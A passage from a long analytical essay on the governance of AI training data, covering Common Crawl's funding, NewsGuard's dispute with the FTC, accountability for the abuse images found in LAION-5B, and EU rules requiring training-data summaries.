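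Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to find disagreements among annotators without relying on complaints. Their method fits a small, readable model to each annotator's past labels to identify which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that person to call a text unsafe. In tests on AI raters, these models predicted more than 80 percent of the labels correctly. A firm could use them to discover that half its staff read a rule differently from the other half, and then ask the developer which reading it wants. It could also use them to identify the people who disagree with the rule and stop giving them work.

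## Independence from funders and governments

A curator is independent if it can make decisions without fear of the people who pay it or can punish it. An annotator who can lose work for questioning a guideline is not free to question it, and an organisation can be in the same position with a donor or a government.

Independence is different from neutrality or having no conflict of interest. Suppose a beekeeper is judging a village honey show. If she prefers heather honey, she isn't neutral. If her brother has entered a jar, she has a conflict of interest, because she has a stake in the result. If the sponsor will cancel next year's show unless its own honey wins, she lacks independence, even if she is fair and has no relatives competing. A curator can also be independent without being neutral, like a rich blogger whom no funder or government can pressure but who compiles a corpus of only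 one party's speeches.

Independence matters to legitimacy because a curator's stated reasons count for less if it was not free to decide differently. A nonprofit may publish excellent criteria, but outsiders can't rely on them if displeasing a donor would force it to close.

### Common Crawl's donors

The Elbaz family's trust funded Common Crawl almost entirely for fifteen years. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, according to Reisner's investigation in The Atlantic. According to press reports, the News Media Alliance, whose members want their articles deleted from the archive, says more than 60 percent of Common Crawl's 2024 donations came from bodies tied to generative AI. In November 2025, Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, described gifts from AI companies and other recent donors as a "small fraction of our overall operating needs". He added that no donor has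 any control over what the organisation collects, publishes or removes.

These two claims measure different things. One is a share of a year's donations and the other is a share of what the organisation needs to operate:

AI share of needs = AI share of donations × (total donations / total needs)

If donations covered all of Common Crawl's needs, the 60 percent tied to generative AI would cover 60 percent of those needs, and Skrenta's description would be wrong for that year. For that 60 percent to cover less than a tenth of the needs, total donations would have to cover less than a sixth, with savings or other income paying for the rest. The two sides may also be counting different donors, since "tied to generative AI" could include chipmakers, cloud companies and foundations as well as AI developers. Skrenta gave no amounts and did not say which year he meant.

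American charities must make their tax returns public. A return shows total donations and total spending, which is enough to calculate the last part of the formula. The public copy usually omits donors' names, so readers can't use it to confirm the 60 percent. Returns also exclude donated services from total donations. Amazon, which has its own AI models, hosts Common Crawl's archive for free. Storing petabytes of data would otherwise be expensive, so Amazon could matter a great deal to Common Crawl without appearing in either side's figure.

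Skrenta's point about control is also narrower than it looks, because a donor can influence staff without giving instructions if they can guess what would upset it. The risk to the organization depends on how much money it would lose and how easily it could replace it. Several small donors with the same interest can matter as much as one large one. If five AI developers each provided 12 percent of the budget, Common Crawl could survive losing any one of them, but restricting bulk downloads might drive away all five.

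Common Crawl's behaviour doesn't show whether AI companies' donations have influenced it. Its refusal to make developers disclose their use of the archive suits those companies, but it left such matters to its users long before they gave it money. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the archive years before donating. Common Crawl's earlier funding, from a single family's trust, kept it independent of the AI industry but almost entirely dependent on its own chairman. Publishing each donor's name and amount every year would let outsiders judge the risk of donor influence, and holding savings equal to a year's costs would reduce it.

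### What NewsGuard sells to AI companies

NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites, has faced a greater threat from a government than from its customers. It has rated 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It scores each site out of 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Publishers can respond before a rating appears, and NewsGuard publishes relevant comments alongside its reasons.

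NewsGuard offers AI companies these ratings for every stage at which a model uses sources. It launched its first AI product with the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data" (NewsGuard, 2023). A later product page, *Detox Your AI*, offers the ratings for training, for retrieval (when a model looks up documents to answer a question) and for keeping unreliable sources out of citations. To check outputs, the company also sells a database of false claims and has analysts try to make a chatbot repeat them.

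AI developers seem to have bought much less data than NewsGuard offers. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, that the "only AI-industry use of our data" had been through a product called FAILSafe for AI, which uses a subset of the data focused on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. If so, no AI developer had used NewsGuard's ratings of American news sites to choose training data, although Skibinski said that any of them could license the full set.

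NewsGuard also has a conflict of interest. It tests chatbots, publishes how often they repeat false claims, and sells products meant to reduce those errors. In January 2023 it reported that ChatGPT had given false or misleading answers to 80 of 100 prompts. It promoted its FAILSafe service with an audit in which leading chatbots repeated a Russian network's false stories 33 percent of the time. The tests may be sound, but the company earns more if the results are bad. This conflict does not make NewsGuard dependent on any particular customer.

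### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

NewsGuard's dispute with the US government began over advertising rather than AI. Software places most online advertisements, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites. Advertising agencies use ratings to avoid placing advertisements on sites that might embarrass their clients, so a low rating can cost a site advertising revenue. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating, had campaigned against NewsGuard since 2022.

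In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, and its chairman from January 2025, accused NewsGuard and a British ratings group of having "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He also wrote that, according to congressional investigators, a State Department office had funded both groups. If so, the government was a customer of NewsGuard under one president and then investigated it under the next.

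On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand contained 31 requests for material going back to 2018, the year NewsGuard was founded. These covered the company's finances, the names of its customers and all documents about its ratings.

A month later the FTC approved a merger between two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. As a condition, it barred the merged company from agreeing with others to steer advertising according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax objected that the condition would not cover NewsGuard. In September the FTC widened the definition of those viewpoints to include opinions about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows journalistic standards, which closely matches what NewsGuard rates.

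### The company's case and the agency's

NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) asked the FTC in January to withdraw the demand. The company sued on 6 February, arguing that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. As evidence of this motive, it cited Ferguson's remarks, including a complaint that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replied that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and that the Constitution would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

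NewsGuard also argued that the investigation was itself a punishment. Its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. It feared that handing over a customer list would scare customers away. It told the FTC that it had less than 0.1 percent of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, too little to be a plausible target for an antitrust case. In April 2025 Ferguson had said that regulators can "cost you a lot of money" until the easiest thing is to do what they say. NewsGuard called this a description of his plan. The FTC told the court that NewsGuard had mischaracterised his remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

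The FTC set out its position in March in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, a decision by Ferguson. Any advertiser may decide on its own not to use a website, but competition law can forbid rivals to make that decision together. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their advertising agencies had done so by agreeing to use the same lists of unsuitable sites. A company that supplies such lists may hold evidence of an agreement or have helped organise it, even if its market share is tiny.

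To prove retaliation, NewsGuard had to show that its speech was protected, that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the FTC would not have sent the demand if it had not wanted to punish that speech. Ferguson assumed the first point for the sake of argument and rejected the other two. NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published in the nine months since the demand arrived. Every such demand costs its recipient money, and the FTC can enforce one only if a court agrees.

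Ferguson defended his motive by pointing out that the demand sent to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding. The other recipients included advertising agencies and trade associations, which had not published ratings like NewsGuard's. He wrote that his earlier remarks were ordinary statements by an official announcing his priorities. He also argued that NewsGuard's 31 requests were not unusual, because the British group had received 29 covering the same years. FTC staff had met NewsGuard's lawyers at least ten times. After receiving 41,183 pages, the staff had reduced the demand to five requests, narrowed four of those, and stopped seeking the company's financial records. NewsGuard answered that the remaining requests were among the most intrusive, because they still covered its customers and its internal correspondence about how it developed its ratings.

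Ferguson also defended the merger condition. Omnicom's purchase would leave fewer large agencies, making it easier for them to coordinate a boycott. The condition didn't name NewsGuard and applied to any similar service. It came after the demand, so it could not have caused the demand.

The FTC sent 17 demands, and the number of recipients is good evidence that it had a purpose besides punishing NewsGuard. It is weaker evidence that the purpose was not political, since an official who disliked news ratings in general could have sent all 17 for that reason.

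### The withdrawal and the appeal

In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms it called "materially identical" to Omnicom's. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, agencies may still consider a publisher's political viewpoint if a client tells them to. The FTC then withdrew its demand for information from NewsGuard, explaining that the settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" (The Washington Times, 2026).

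That explanation fits both sides' accounts. If NewsGuard was mainly a source of evidence, the FTC no longer needed it once the agencies had settled. If NewsGuard was the target, the FTC had already achieved its aim, because four of the largest ad buyers could no longer use ratings like NewsGuard's by default. Clients can still ask for the ratings, but as the history of Shutterstock's word list shows, much of a tool's influence comes from people who never chose it.

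NewsGuard still wanted an injunction, a court order to stop the FTC from enforcing the Omnicom condition. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused because the company had not shown irreparable harm, damage that a later judgment could not put right. She left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed at once and argued that the financial burden of the investigation restricted its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on 6 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked the company's lawyer what kind of harm it had suffered. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

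Friedrich's reason for refusing the injunction leaves open whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard. Judges have come closer to answering that question in a parallel case. Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, received a demand in the same investigation after reporting that advertisements on the social network X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. In August 2025 a judge blocked that demand as a "straightforward First Amendment violation", and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the block in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

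U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that the two judges in the majority wrote that the FTC had not specified in its demand what law Media Matters might have broken or what conduct it was investigating, but that it could still prove a legitimate motive. The third judge disagreed and saw Ferguson's comments as part of a "campaign against censorship". In May 2026 Media Matters dropped its case after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand, so the appeal court did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated.

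### Neutrality as a condition of sale

None of the advertising settlements stops an AI developer from using NewsGuard's ratings. The government puts more direct pressure on developers through the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

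The order's principles govern what a model writes and set no rules about which documents it may be trained on. They could still affect training data, because choosing examples and writing guidelines for annotators are among the main ways a developer builds a judgement into a model. Vendors can comply by disclosing, for example, their standing instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask for documents such as model cards or data cards, which summarise how a developer made a system. A vendor may therefore have to describe its data choices, but the order doesn't require it to change any particular one.

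Common Crawl and Hugging Face have no duties under the order when they publish a dataset, but the order could affect them through developers. A developer with a large government contract might avoid a source of ratings that officials call partisan, even if the ratings are accurate. It would probably do so for all its customers, because training a separate model for the government is expensive. This prediction is based on the developer's incentives, and the order's wording gives developers wide latitude to act differently.

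The best defence of the order is that the government is a customer. It can refuse to buy a biased chatbot, just as a school can refuse to buy a biased textbook, and developers remain free to sell other chatbots to everyone else. But a customer this powerful can also influence what developers sell to others. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made aid groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for federal money, because the rule governed their speech outside the programme the money paid for. By the same reasoning, the government has a stronger claim to control how its own chatbot responds than to influence a corpus used to train everyone's chatbots. The order is also not neutral, since the only ideology it singles out is one the president opposes.

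### Telling oversight from coercion

A regulator has to be able to demand documents before it has proof, because companies that make secret agreements rarely volunteer the evidence. A demand can therefore be expensive and unwelcome without being coercive. Officials may also criticise a curator as bluntly as anyone else, but they should not use the power of their office to punish an opinion, even indirectly. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group. The politics were the reverse of NewsGuard's case, but in both a critic of the regulator complained of pressure on businesses that the critic dealt with.

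The FTC's legal theory would still hold if the political opinions were reversed, because a secret pact among advertisers to withhold money from left-wing sites would be just as illegal. Ferguson's complaint about a "free pass" for left-leaning outlets fits the theory less well, because whether NewsGuard rates MSNBC too generously has no bearing on whether advertisers made a pact.

The remedy should also match the wrong. If the problem is that rival agencies agree on whom to boycott, the FTC can forbid them to agree. The Omnicom condition goes further because it restricts a single agency's arrangement with a single ratings company, and only when the ratings concern politics, truth or journalistic standards. The FTC could reply that an agency buys advertising for many competing clients, so applying one list to all of them has much the same effect as an agreement among them. That is a reasonable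 argument against any shared list, but it doesn't explain why judgements about accuracy need a special rule. On this evidence, the investigation looks more like oversight than the merger condition does, especially since staff narrowed it.

Proper oversight also needs someone other than the accuser to decide disputes. Ferguson wrote the decision that rejected NewsGuard's complaint about his own remarks. NewsGuard went to court, but by then it had spent months producing documents. A small dataset maintainer with no lawyers would probably have given in much earlier, or stopped publishing whatever had attracted attention.

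Complete freedom from officials also leaves a site with little recourse in court against a rating it considers unfair. Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low rating, sued NewsGuard in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion. The same rule shields NewsGuard from a hostile government. A site can still send comments or change its practices, and NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved theirs after dealing with it. That may be good for readers, but it also shows the company's power. When a publisher disputes a rating, NewsGuard judges the complaint against itself, much as Ferguson did. An outside panel chosen by neither NewsGuard's customers nor the government could hear those complaints without giving officials any say over the ratings.

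## What accountability requires, tested on LAION-5B

An outside panel for complaints about NewsGuard would make the company more accountable only if NewsGuard had to answer the panel's questions and could face consequences for answering badly. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a single journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

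The treasurer of a beekeeping club is accountable in this sense. She presents the accounts at the annual meeting, members ask why the club spent so much on jars, and they can vote her out. She is accountable even if they don't, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who can only criticise an agency still has some power over it if parliament is likely to act on the criticism.

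If the treasurer only pinned the accounts to a noticeboard, she would be transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular would have the job of questioning her. Responsibility is wider and includes a duty to do the job well even when nobody checks, so an honest treasurer of a club that never meets is responsible but not accountable. Legitimacy concerns her right to the post. Someone who had seized it could answer every question at the meeting and still lack that right.

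### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, list seven mechanisms by which people hold powerful organisations to account. Four rely mainly on delegation, in which the people who gave an actor its power judge how it used it:

- Hierarchical: superiors can demote or dismiss their subordinates.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another.
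- Fiscal: funders can demand reports and withhold money.
- Legal: courts can enforce formal rules.

The other three involve participation by people outside the chain of delegation:

- Market: customers and investors can go elsewhere.
- Peer: similar organisations can refuse to cooperate.
- Reputational: the wider public can think less of the actor.

All seven operate after the event, though fear of them can change behaviour beforehand. Grant and Keohane point out that activists usually start nonprofits on their own initiative, so nobody has delegated power to these organisations, and few of them answer to anyone but their donors and members. This seldom leads to serious abuse while a nonprofit is weak, but the problem grows with its influence.

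LAION, the German nonprofit that turns Common Crawl's archive into datasets for image models, gained influence quickly. Its 2022 dataset, LAION-5B, had 5.85 billion entries. Each contained a caption, a few automatically generated scores and the web address of a picture, which users downloaded themselves. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of the dataset.

### Two years of warnings

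*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) was the first serious audit. It examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, soon after its release, and found that searches for ordinary words about women and nationalities returned pornography. Of the 34,516 entries whose captions included "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 11,782 (34 percent) also contained a term from a short list associated with pornography. LAION's own safety label marked only 164 of these as unsafe. The list was crude, since it included "hot" and "adult", but a gap that large still suggested that the label was unreliable. The paper also warned that collections scraped from the web can include illegal images of sexual abuse.

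LAION's peers could publish a judgement but could not demand a reply. LAION went on to release LAION-5B, which was fourteen times as large as LAION-400M. Its sponsors included Hugging Face and Stability AI, a company behind Stable Diffusion. As funders, they could ask questions, but they also had an interest in getting the data. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, recalls that the paper on LAION-5B was rated among the best at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If peers affected LAION's incentives at this stage, they probably encouraged it to continue in the same way.

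Individual complaints achieved little more, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In 2021 a researcher asked in LAION's public chat how it dealt with illegal material. Its lead engineer answered that the team had tried to remove such things but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody used Hugging Face's site to report an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. When a German photographer asked LAION to leave out his pictures, it billed him $979, and the dispute went to court.

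*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, November 2023), a second audit, ran a hate-speech detector on 16 million captions. The share it classed as hateful, targeted or aggressive was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in the English part of LAION-5B, an increase of at least 12 percent allowing for the margins of error. Between the two releases, LAION had loosened its rule for matching pictures to captions, which may explain some of the increase. The audit relied on a single detector, so it is better evidence of a difference between the datasets than of how much hate speech either contained.

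Up to this point, LAION had given some explanations and its critics had passed judgement, but no forum could require LAION to answer or impose consequences on it.

### How Stanford established its finding

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, began looking for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B in September 2023, after an outsider had raised concerns about the dataset and failed to get anyone to act. A first check of the entries that worried the outsider found nothing, but Thiel used it to work out how to search properly.

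The search was difficult because American researchers may not look at such images, even to confirm what they are. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) therefore relied on fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a picture. Thiel started with entries that LAION's own scores marked as probably explicit and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks pictures against known abuse images and can recognise slightly altered copies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, then checked the matches. Thiel used the confirmed cases to find further candidates, and also used a classifier and a list of exact fingerprints from two American child-safety organisations.

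The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked and the fingerprint lists cover only images that somebody has already reported. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what the search had found.

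Even the highest of these estimates is a tiny share of 5.85 billion entries. But anyone who had downloaded all the pictures probably possessed illegal images, and some victims appeared repeatedly. Thiel was less sure how much the images had affected the models trained on them.

### Withdrawal and return

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its notice, LAION (2023) called this a temporary step taken "in an abundance of caution". It also reported a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and acknowledged that European privacy law required such data to be deleted immediately.

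This was the closest the affair came to accountability in Bovens's sense. The commissioner was a definite forum, with legal power over LAION as a German association. The press was a second forum, and could damage LAION's reputation. Because both acted at once, outsiders can't tell which one led LAION to withdraw the data, or whether the report alone would have been enough. LAION reported no fine or other penalty.

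The fullest explanation came eight months later, when LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had supplied fingerprints of about 16 million known or suspected abuse images, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints of the dataset's images that it had kept from an earlier study, so nobody had to open a link. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

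If LAION had deleted only the suspect links, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to suspected abuse images. LAION avoided this by also removing about 65 million other entries, which it chose by safety score and keywords. A second, stricter version leaves out 176 million.

LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on exact matches with known material, some of it behind dead links. The fingerprints matched only identical files, so they would miss a known picture that someone had resized, as well as any picture missing from the lists. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes larger estimates. The cleaned dataset may still be safer than the count implies, because the 65 million other deletions probably removed some cases that the fingerprints missed.

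LAION also objected that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it can fix a fault before criminals hear of it. The complaint is fair because publicity could have led people to the links while the dataset was still online. But an earlier report had gone seven months without a reply. A private warning with a short, fixed deadline would have given LAION time to act without letting it delay.

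### What withdrawal leaves behind

By the time LAION acted, other people had copied the dataset, made smaller datasets from it and trained models on it. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that most of the harm came from models, not from the list of links. Stanford recommended that platforms stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel reported in *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) that Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face around the time of the cleaned release. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

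Books3 had a similar history. A lone programmer assembled this collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, from pirated copies, and EleutherAI included it in the Pile. The website that hosted it took it down in 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance. Meta had already used it to train its first Llama model, and the takedown did not change that model.

Older image collections show how long such material can last. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after researchers found racist and sexist slurs among its labels, and asked people to delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a small dataset drawn from it, remains a standard test in machine learning, although none of its ten categories, such as cats and lorries, has an offensive label. Corrections can also fail when the old version stays available. In 2019 the curators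 of ImageNet, another image collection, recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people. Birhane and colleagues found that Google was still training new models on the uncorrected version, and that a 2021 contest expressly allowed its use.

Withdrawing a dataset stops the easiest downloads, and later users can no longer plead ignorance. Withdrawal is most useful early, before others have built on the data. Releasing a replacement can do more, because people with old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new version. LAION urged them to do this, but nobody is responsible for checking whether they did.

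Re-LAION-5B also requires users to state their affiliation and agree to conditions. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *COMMONS-BASED DATA SET GOVERNANCE FOR AI*, recommend such controlled access for some data, under the care of trusted institutions. A curator that knows its users can warn them about faults found later. LAION makes limited use of this control. It strongly advises against using the data in industry, but its licence permits commercial use.

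Access controls can also make audits harder. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was open, and he suspects that companies' secret datasets have the same problem to varying degrees. LAION therefore suffered for a fault that its more secretive competitors may share. Thiel also noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data. If openness brings only punishment, curators will learn to hide their data. A better arrangement would let independent auditors examine closed datasets too. LAION has nevertheless stayed in open data, and its *News & releases* announces a collection of 13 million hours of video.

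### Many hands

After the Stanford report, 404 Media asked several of the organisations involved for comment. LAION said it offered only links. Hugging Face said users were responsible for what they uploaded. Stability AI said Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the data. Google said it had used only LAION-400M, for a model it never released. All of these statements may be true, but together they leave nobody answerable for the result.

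Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it inside a single organisation. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold its head answerable for everyone below, blame every member equally, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding the whole liable doesn't work for a training corpus, because its curators and developers share no legal identity. Holding the head answerable suits an annotation firm, whose customer can answer to the public and then question the firm under their contract, but developers had no such contract with LAION. Blaming everyone equally would treat a student who downloaded the links like the people who compiled them. Judging each party by its contribution is the fairest method, but it requires a way to decide what each should have done.

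### Filtering at collection or at use

One answer is Common Crawl's policy of leaving such choices to developers, so that filtering happens, as its director told Baack, "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". The best argument for this policy is that developers need different filters, and deleting data at the source makes the choice for all of them. A developer whose model will illustrate children's stories, for example, needs a stricter filter than one whose model will generate stock photographs.

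LAION's critics accept part of this argument. In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues objected to curators setting a single threshold for everyone. They wanted curators to publish several scores for each entry, covering both picture and caption, along with evidence of what different thresholds remove, so that users could make an informed choice. Users would then choose the threshold, but the curator would still be responsible for providing adequate scores. LAION's scores were inadequate because they covered only the pictures and missed abusive captions on harmless pictures.

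Baack goes further and argues that Common Crawl and developers share responsibility. Common Crawl could test how much toxic material each crawl contains and publish the results, and developers could filter more carefully and document what they did. Baack also proposes that specialist organisations maintain filtered versions of the archive, because developers who publish a filtered version as a step towards their own model tend not to update it after criticism.

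Users' different needs don't justify leaving them to filter out images of child abuse, because no AI developer has a legitimate reason to want such images. Leaving the filtering to users also means that each of them has to repeat it. At PhotoDNA's default limit of five pictures a second, one user would need about 37 years to check all of LAION-5B. Some users will filter badly or not at all. If 100 teams download a dataset and each has a 90 percent chance of filtering it properly, about ten will fail.

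Curators have a financial incentive to put size before careful filtering. LAION estimated in 2021 that it could add a billion entries for every $5,000 it raised, and Birhane and colleagues contrasted this with the far greater cost of careful filtering. A curator that publishes first and leaves the cleaning to others gets the credit for the dataset while they deal with its faults. Similarly, LAION released its list under a permissive licence but left users to deal with the copyright in the pictures, which the auditors called a "diffusion of responsibility".

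### Dividing duties by knowledge, control and cost

A reasonable rule is to give each duty to whoever knows about the problem or could easily discover it, has the power to fix it, and can do so with the least total burden. That includes the burden on others, such as researchers who would lose material they need. Different duties can therefore fall on different parties.

Under the rule, LAION is accountable for known abuse images. It had to process every picture to compare it with its caption, so it could have checked the picture's fingerprint against those of known abuse images at the same time. Thiel told Hendrix that, with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have removed all the known images while building the dataset. Common Crawl was much less able to help, because it stores few pictures. It could compare web addresses with a list of those known to host abuse images, but when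 LAION did this with the Internet Watch Foundation's list, it found only one match.

For offensive but legal material, the curator should supply the scores and the developer should decide what to use. The developer knows what its model is for and controls what goes into training, so it must also answer for using explicit material that LAION's scores had already flagged. A platform that hosts copies can remove them once someone reports a fault. Anyone who discovers a fault has at least a duty to report it, which takes little effort.

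A rule based only on what a curator knew could reward curators for not checking their data. One forensic researcher told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know". The rule therefore has to count what a curator could easily have discovered. Fear of the law is a better excuse for not checking, since even searching for these images can be a crime in the United States, but LAION's later work with fingerprints showed a way to check for them without viewing anything.

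Small nonprofits might also object that they cannot afford such checks. LAION says that its resources are too limited to clean up the public web on its own. That is true, but it did not have to publish more than five billion links. The burden of checking should be weighed against the drawbacks of publishing a smaller dataset or publishing later. On the same page, LAION takes "full accountability" for the accuracy of its publications but disclaims responsibility for the content its links lead to. The rule would hold LAION to the first statement for anything it could have checked.

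Duties have little effect unless someone can enforce them. The table shows who can hold each kind of curator to account through each of Grant and Keohane's mechanisms, with a dash where hardly anyone can. Donors and customers can act directly, but people harmed by curators' choices, such as abuse victims and speakers of dialects that get filtered out, have to rely mainly on the law or on publicity.

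| Mechanism | Web archive (Common Crawl) | Dataset maintainer (LAION) | Author of a free word list (Shutterstock) | Free scoring service (Perspective) | Annotation firm (Surge AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Its board, over staff | Its leaders, over contributors | The company, over staff | Google, over Jigsaw | Managers, over annotators |
| Supervisory | – | – | – | – | Developers, through contracts |
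| Fiscal | Donors | Sponsors | – | Google | – |
| Legal | Courts, mainly on copyright | Courts and data protection regulators | – | Courts, in principle | Courts, so far on employment |
| Market | – | – | – | – | Developers, who can switch firms |
| Peer | Researchers who use the archive | Other researchers and auditors | Projects that copy the list | Researchers who use the scores | – |
| Reputational | Publishers and the press | The press and child-protection groups | Researchers, weakly | Researchers and the press | The press, mostly after leaks |

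## Disclosure rules and legal liability

Without information, courts and the press can do little for people harmed by a curator's choices. A newspaper, for example, can't sue over its articles if it doesn't know who copied them. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require AI developers to disclose their training data. These duties fall almost entirely on developers, but anyone who copies protected work can be liable under copyright law, including a volunteer who has never built a model.

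### The European Union's training summary

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, using an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this duty to every stage of training and to models released under open licences, which the Act excuses from some other paperwork. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

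Providers must name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its kind used in training. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens. It would not have to name a 20-billion-token corpus in a small language, even if the model learned the language from nothing else. Providers need only give a general description of private datasets that are not already publicly known. For data licensed from its owners, they need only say that they have such licences and whether these cover text, images, audio or video.

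The rules on crawlers are stricter. A provider must name its crawler, say how it treats paywalls and robots.txt, and list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. For a crawl that covered as many domains as Common Crawl's did in November 2026, the list would have about 3.4 million entries. Smaller companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Pages that a provider takes from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so it doesn't have to list their domains.

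The disclosure form covers filtering in much less detail. A provider must describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, for example with blocklists or classifiers. Under the form, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as choosing text to make the model more capable, so a provider need not mention a classifier it used to select text for quality. It must describe any data that people labelled for it, but need not name the firm that hired the labellers. Anthropic, for example, could comply without mentioning Surge.

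The Commission left these gaps to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". A competitor could profit from knowing exactly how a developer mixes its sources, but would gain little from the name of a free word list. Before the form appeared, Open Future (2024), a European think tank, had argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information about training content.

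### What a published summary reveals

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and lists large public datasets in one sentence: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." OpenAI doesn't say which of the archive's crawls it used. It also ticks the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets without naming any. Omitting the names would be correct only if no dataset exceeded 3 percent of the public data of its type. For images, that would require at least 34 datasets.

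OpenAI says it filtered the data "for quality and safety", but doesn't say what it counted as quality, which examples it used or how much it removed. The only list it names is the US government's list of notorious markets for piracy, which it used as a signal when excluding websites. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, but doesn't confirm that it used either. On annotation, it says that "OpenAI and our vendors" created some data and that experienced professionals helped, but it names no vendor. Its two sentences on private data from other third parties also appear in its summary for GPT-5.2, with only the model's name changed.

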